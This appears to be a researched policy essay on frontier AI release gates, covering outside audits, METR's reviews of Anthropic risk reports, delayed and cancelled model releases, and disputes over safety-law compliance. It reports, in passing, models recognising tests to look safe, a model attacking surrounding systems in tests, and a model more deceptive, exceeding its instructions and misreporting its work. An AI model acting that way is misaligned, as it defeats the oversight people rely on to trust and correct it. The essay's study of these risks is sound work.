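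Anthropic's August Risk Report uses a similar structure for the danger that its models pursue harmful goals of their own. It divides the argument into eight main claims, some of which are backups in case others are wrong. For example, one claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and another is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

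If the chance of such misalignment were 5%, and Anthropic's protections had a 40% chance of failing to contain it, the chance of an uncontained case would be 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. That is much safer than relying on either claim alone. But the 40% has to be the failure rate for a model that is actually misaligned. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A misaligned model that recognised the tests could look safe in them and also be better than average at avoiding the protections.

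A safety case lets a critic identify the exact step that fails, which is harder with a system card that lists dozens of scores. But the developer still writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and some claims are nearly impossible to prove. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has not missed an important way for things to go wrong. An outside reviewer is most useful for claims like this.

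### Four levels of assurance

Outside reviews vary widely in depth, so a reader who learns only that someone "audited" a model can't tell how much to trust the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Cost |
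|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of a model and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, interviews with staff | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
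| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

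An AAL-1 auditor of Alder 3 would run some tests and mostly take the developer's word for the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the 40 attempts, compare the tested model with the one customers use, read the decision record and interview the evaluator who objected. Such an auditor could conclude, in an example from Brundage and colleagues, that the company's staff had reproducible results and that "the release gate was followed for this deployment".

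The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimated that AAL-2 could become feasible by the middle of that year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if developers and funders invested heavily soon.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2, because skilled auditors are scarcer. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if audits become common. But the paper includes a clear account of what cheaper audits can't detect, which makes it more credible.

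Audit results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. If Alder's developer gave the model a new tool in April, the audit would not support the release until someone checked the change.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

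Lawyers disagree on how much the audit covers. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, along with an assessment of internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with one section, on safety frameworks. The narrower reading seems better because it follows the law's wording. On that reading, an auditor would not have to check whether the company reported incidents on time.

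The auditor compares the company with its own framework. According to Latham & Watkins, the question is whether the developer has "substantially complied". A company that promises little could therefore pass every year while releasing dangerous models. An honest audit would still be an improvement, because it could catch a company that claims to have run a test when it didn't.

The law requires that auditors get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The law firm summaries don't mention a right to test the models, so whether auditors can run their own evaluations may depend on what counts as "reasonably necessary". An auditor who can only read files could confirm that the figure in Alder's record is 6 in 40, but couldn't discover that a better prompt would have produced 20 in 40.

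Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other apart from payment for the audit, and McDermott notes that the payment can't depend on the results. But the developer still hires the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

Brundage and colleagues propose addressing this with cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a body that inspects the auditors. In American finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit listed companies. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

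The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations in the federal programme. The director of the NSA both sets the test for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The research centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

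Auditor competence may be the hardest requirement to meet. Illinois auditors must have demonstrated expertise, including in frontier model safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for assessing AI companies as nascent. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start left about a year and a half to build the expertise.

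The public will see only part of the audit's findings. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That summary could state that the company complied but leave out the weakest evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has voluntarily reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its access differed each time. The reviews cover misaligned models and automated research, not biology or hacking, but they are among the best-documented outside checks of a developer's reasoning.

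METR (2025) reviewed a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It read the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review changed several times as a result.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had treated one missing survey response as a negative answer, and thought the survey was too small and poorly worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

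Its next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August Risk Report's section on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had less access than even AAL-1 requires under Brundage and colleagues' standard, since an AAL-1 auditor also tests the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.

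Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Because developers are working hard to remove those limits, the conclusion gives little reassurance about later models such as Mythos 5.2.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

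The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

In November, METR published two reviews based on much greater access. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

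METR's greater access meant that readers could check less of its evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers advance faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where experts could disagree.

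*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could help set standards, and readers could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems. METR published its methods, but not its prompts or code.

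Cotra's argument is strong for loss of control, where scientists don't yet agree on what to measure. It applies less well to biology and hacking, because a complete record of a successful test may include the pathogen protocol or the working exploit. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a redacted version. Reed and colleagues scored the biology reports, and where a company had withheld details as sensitive, they gave credit for those details only if a third party attested to them.

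## Have the gates changed what companies release?

The gates have changed what companies release, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 they delayed, narrowed or cancelled several releases because of safety concerns, and the US government restricted two more. Over the same period, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own published rules, and four leading companies weakened their promises to pause.

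### Delayed, narrowed and cancelled releases

| Case in 2026 | What changed | Main reason given | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Launch with extra safeguards | OpenAI's first "High" rating for cybersecurity | OpenAI, under its framework |
| Anthropic's Mythos models, February to June | No general access | Cyber safeguards not ready | Anthropic, without a formal threshold |
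| Claude Fable 5, June | 19 days offline, then a new classifier | Reported jailbreak | US government |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | About 20 approved customers for 13 days | Cyber ability | US government, with OpenAI's agreement |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Delays to development and release; limited access to advanced cyber functions | "Critical" cyber rating | OpenAI, under its framework |
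| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Cancelled release | Poor alignment tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next models, November | Pause in general releases; limits on internal use | Classifiers and monitoring not good enough | Anthropic |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks, but added its most extensive cyber safeguards as a precaution. The company's threshold therefore changed how it launched the model.

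Commercial motives are harder to rule out for Mythos. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company first had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June to offer them generally. He wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the restricted launch as a publicity stunt. A restricted launch can attract attention and still reduce sales. Amodei was also defending his company against a critic when he described the lost lead.

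GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a formal threshold delaying a release. OpenAI launched it 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. In the weeks before launch, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. It also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, although Astra had no part in the incident. In a test based on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Astra behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in UK AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks.

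Most customers faced only a short wait for Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users would get it "in the coming days". The restrictions on its most advanced cyber functions were meant to last longer.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured how well it stayed within its authorised scope and how well it reported what it had done.

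Those tests measured behaviour, not dual-use ability, but the two are connected because OpenAI requires that a model with Astra's cyber skills also be kept from taking unauthorised actions. The company also had commercial reasons to cancel, since a model that misreports its work is a worse product and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it.

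Reports differ on what was postponed in Anthropic's November delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a six-week delay to the next model's pretraining, from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) also describes a training delay. Anthropic probably delayed both, since Amodei separately describes pausing general releases until the classifiers improve. Delaying training sets the company back more than delaying sales alone, because it also slows research.

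Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. The cases in the table fit that description, which also seems to apply to OpenAI.

### Missing reports and disputed promises

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. It said it had waited because the early version was experimental. That label made little difference to the risk, since the public could already use the model.

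OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). California's law now bases the duty to report on training compute, so a company can't avoid it by saying a model isn't frontier.

A more serious allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over harm to a user's mental health, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. This is one side's account, but a company could weaken a gate this way without its system card revealing it.

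The first public dispute under California's AI safety law began in February 2026, days after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research once its cyber rating reaches High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

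OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also thought the wording was clear.

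OpenAI's position has two weaknesses. The company admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It also published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders could not have known that interpretation before OpenAI applied it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document California requires. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

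OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its system cards and its Preparedness Framework. It used that framework to rate Astra's cyber ability, but according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but the law also requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Unless OpenAI published one elsewhere, this complaint looks stronger than the one in February. Three violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

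Companies in China publish safety results much less often. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, and the results of China's required security assessments go to the regulator.

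Companies have also changed their promises. In December 2025, METR counted nine company policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Both counts included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By June 2026, all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then delayed more releases that year under weaker commitments. The delays therefore depended heavily on the judgment of current executives, who could decide differently next time.

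### How outside groups rate the companies

For the AI Safety Index, seven experts used public documents and a company survey to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each company's score is the average of the experts' grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of about 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

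In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, only ten of the 37 indicators concern risk assessment or safety frameworks. The others cover subjects such as current harms and information sharing, so a company's overall grade could rise without any improvement in its release gates. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and individual grades are secret, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed. One panellist is president of Encode, where Calvin works. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI delayed Astra or cancelled its successor.

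*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed method, scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

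These scores rate what companies have written down, so OpenAI's score would not change if it cancelled a dangerous model or left out a promised risk tier.

There is less evidence on whether companies keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights. Poor security matters for dual-use capabilities because a thief who copies the weights can get around every later gate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks of compliance with the newer frameworks are still limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and little information is public. Brundage and colleagues add that, by some analyses, the quality of public reporting has declined.

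### Use inside the company

Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about two months before its launch partners got access in April, and about four months before the public did. Its own researchers used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws before the partner programme began. A model can therefore have serious effects, good or bad, before it reaches the gate that outsiders watch most closely.

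The Hugging Face break-in shows what can go wrong during this period. After retesting its safeguards, OpenAI concluded that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, so its own testers were using a less protected system than its customers were.

Companies have begun to close this gap. OpenAI now monitors internal use with systems like those it uses for its public Astra models. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using a new model to train later ones, and it has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

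These steps are voluntary and recent. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before, not after, staff use a model widely. Cancelling a public release doesn't remove these risks, because staff may still be able to use the model.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Nobody can observe the harm that would have happened if a company had released a model without a gate. Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, but some of those users may have been harmless, and others might have failed in the laboratory even with the model's help.

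The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. In the earlier invented example, an unprotected model raised each of 1,000 attackers' chances of success by 1 in 10,000. The chance that the model causes no successful attacks in a year is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90.

With a gate that prevents 99% of the added risk, the chance of a quiet year is about 99.9%. A quiet year is therefore likely whether or not the gate works. Someone who was 50% sure that the gate worked should be only about 52% sure after one quiet year and 73% sure after ten.

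Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but their number depends on attackers' skill, the price of AI and how well people patch their software, as well as on the gates. A rise in attacks doesn't mean the gates have failed, since the rise might have been larger without them.

### Open models

A gate on one company's model is much less useful once attackers can download an equally capable model. This may happen soon in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that, in October, Anthropic said China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, has usually published its models' weights. RUSI wrote in June that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed sharply, though closed models were still best at reasoning about exploits.

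Attackers already use open models. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. They used existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the centre had seen.

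These findings support part of the objection. Gates on the most advanced models do little against attackers satisfied with a cheap open model. But some attackers still pay for resold access, which suggests that hosted models offer them something more. Developers can act against resellers by checking identities and closing accounts. By Anthropic's account, even a well-resourced attacker, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used a commercially available hosted model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

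A temporary gate can still be useful. Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in April, so they had about six months with it before Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up. The benefit depends on how many flaws they patched in that time. In biology, where defenders have no equivalent of a quick software patch, a delay of the same length would probably help less.

### Defenders' access

Restrictions meant to stop attackers also slow down the people who protect software. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It warned that they might interrupt defensive work and even long-running tasks unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work.

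RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have, which makes it hard for them to plan their work or judge a model's abilities. Foreign defenders also worry about losing a tool overnight by order of the US government, which the suspension of Fable 5 showed was possible.

Such friction could leave many flaws open to attackers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with full access fix 100 a month. If attackers get an equal model after six months, all 600 flaws will have been fixed. If restrictions halve the defenders' speed, 300 will remain. That is a serious drawback, but without any gate the attackers would have had the model on the first day, when all 600 flaws were open.

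Admitting trusted defenders faster is therefore the best reply to this objection, since removing the gate would help attackers more. RUSI also warns that attention to frontier models may distract organisations from basics such as authentication and phishing protection. The National Cyber Security Centre's findings support that warning.

### Large companies' advantage

Reviews can favour big developers through cost or through secrecy. If a full set of tests costs $2 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. The revenue thresholds in the American state laws mostly avoid this problem.

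Secrecy is the larger problem in the United States, because most smaller developers were not at the White House's preview of its review framework. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published, according to Stan. RUSI says that a close relationship with government reviewers can help a company win public contracts and keep competitors out.

Large developers may also support regulation because it hinders their rivals. In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen a safety law that OpenAI had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law could protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Even if this is OpenAI's motive, the stricter law could still be a good idea, because it could reduce risk as well as benefit OpenAI.

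Government laboratories could reduce small developers' costs by running some of the tests themselves, and published criteria would remove much of the advantage of private briefings. RUSI argues that a shared standard would also help large companies, because each must now negotiate its own terms with the government and has little support if it wants to refuse.
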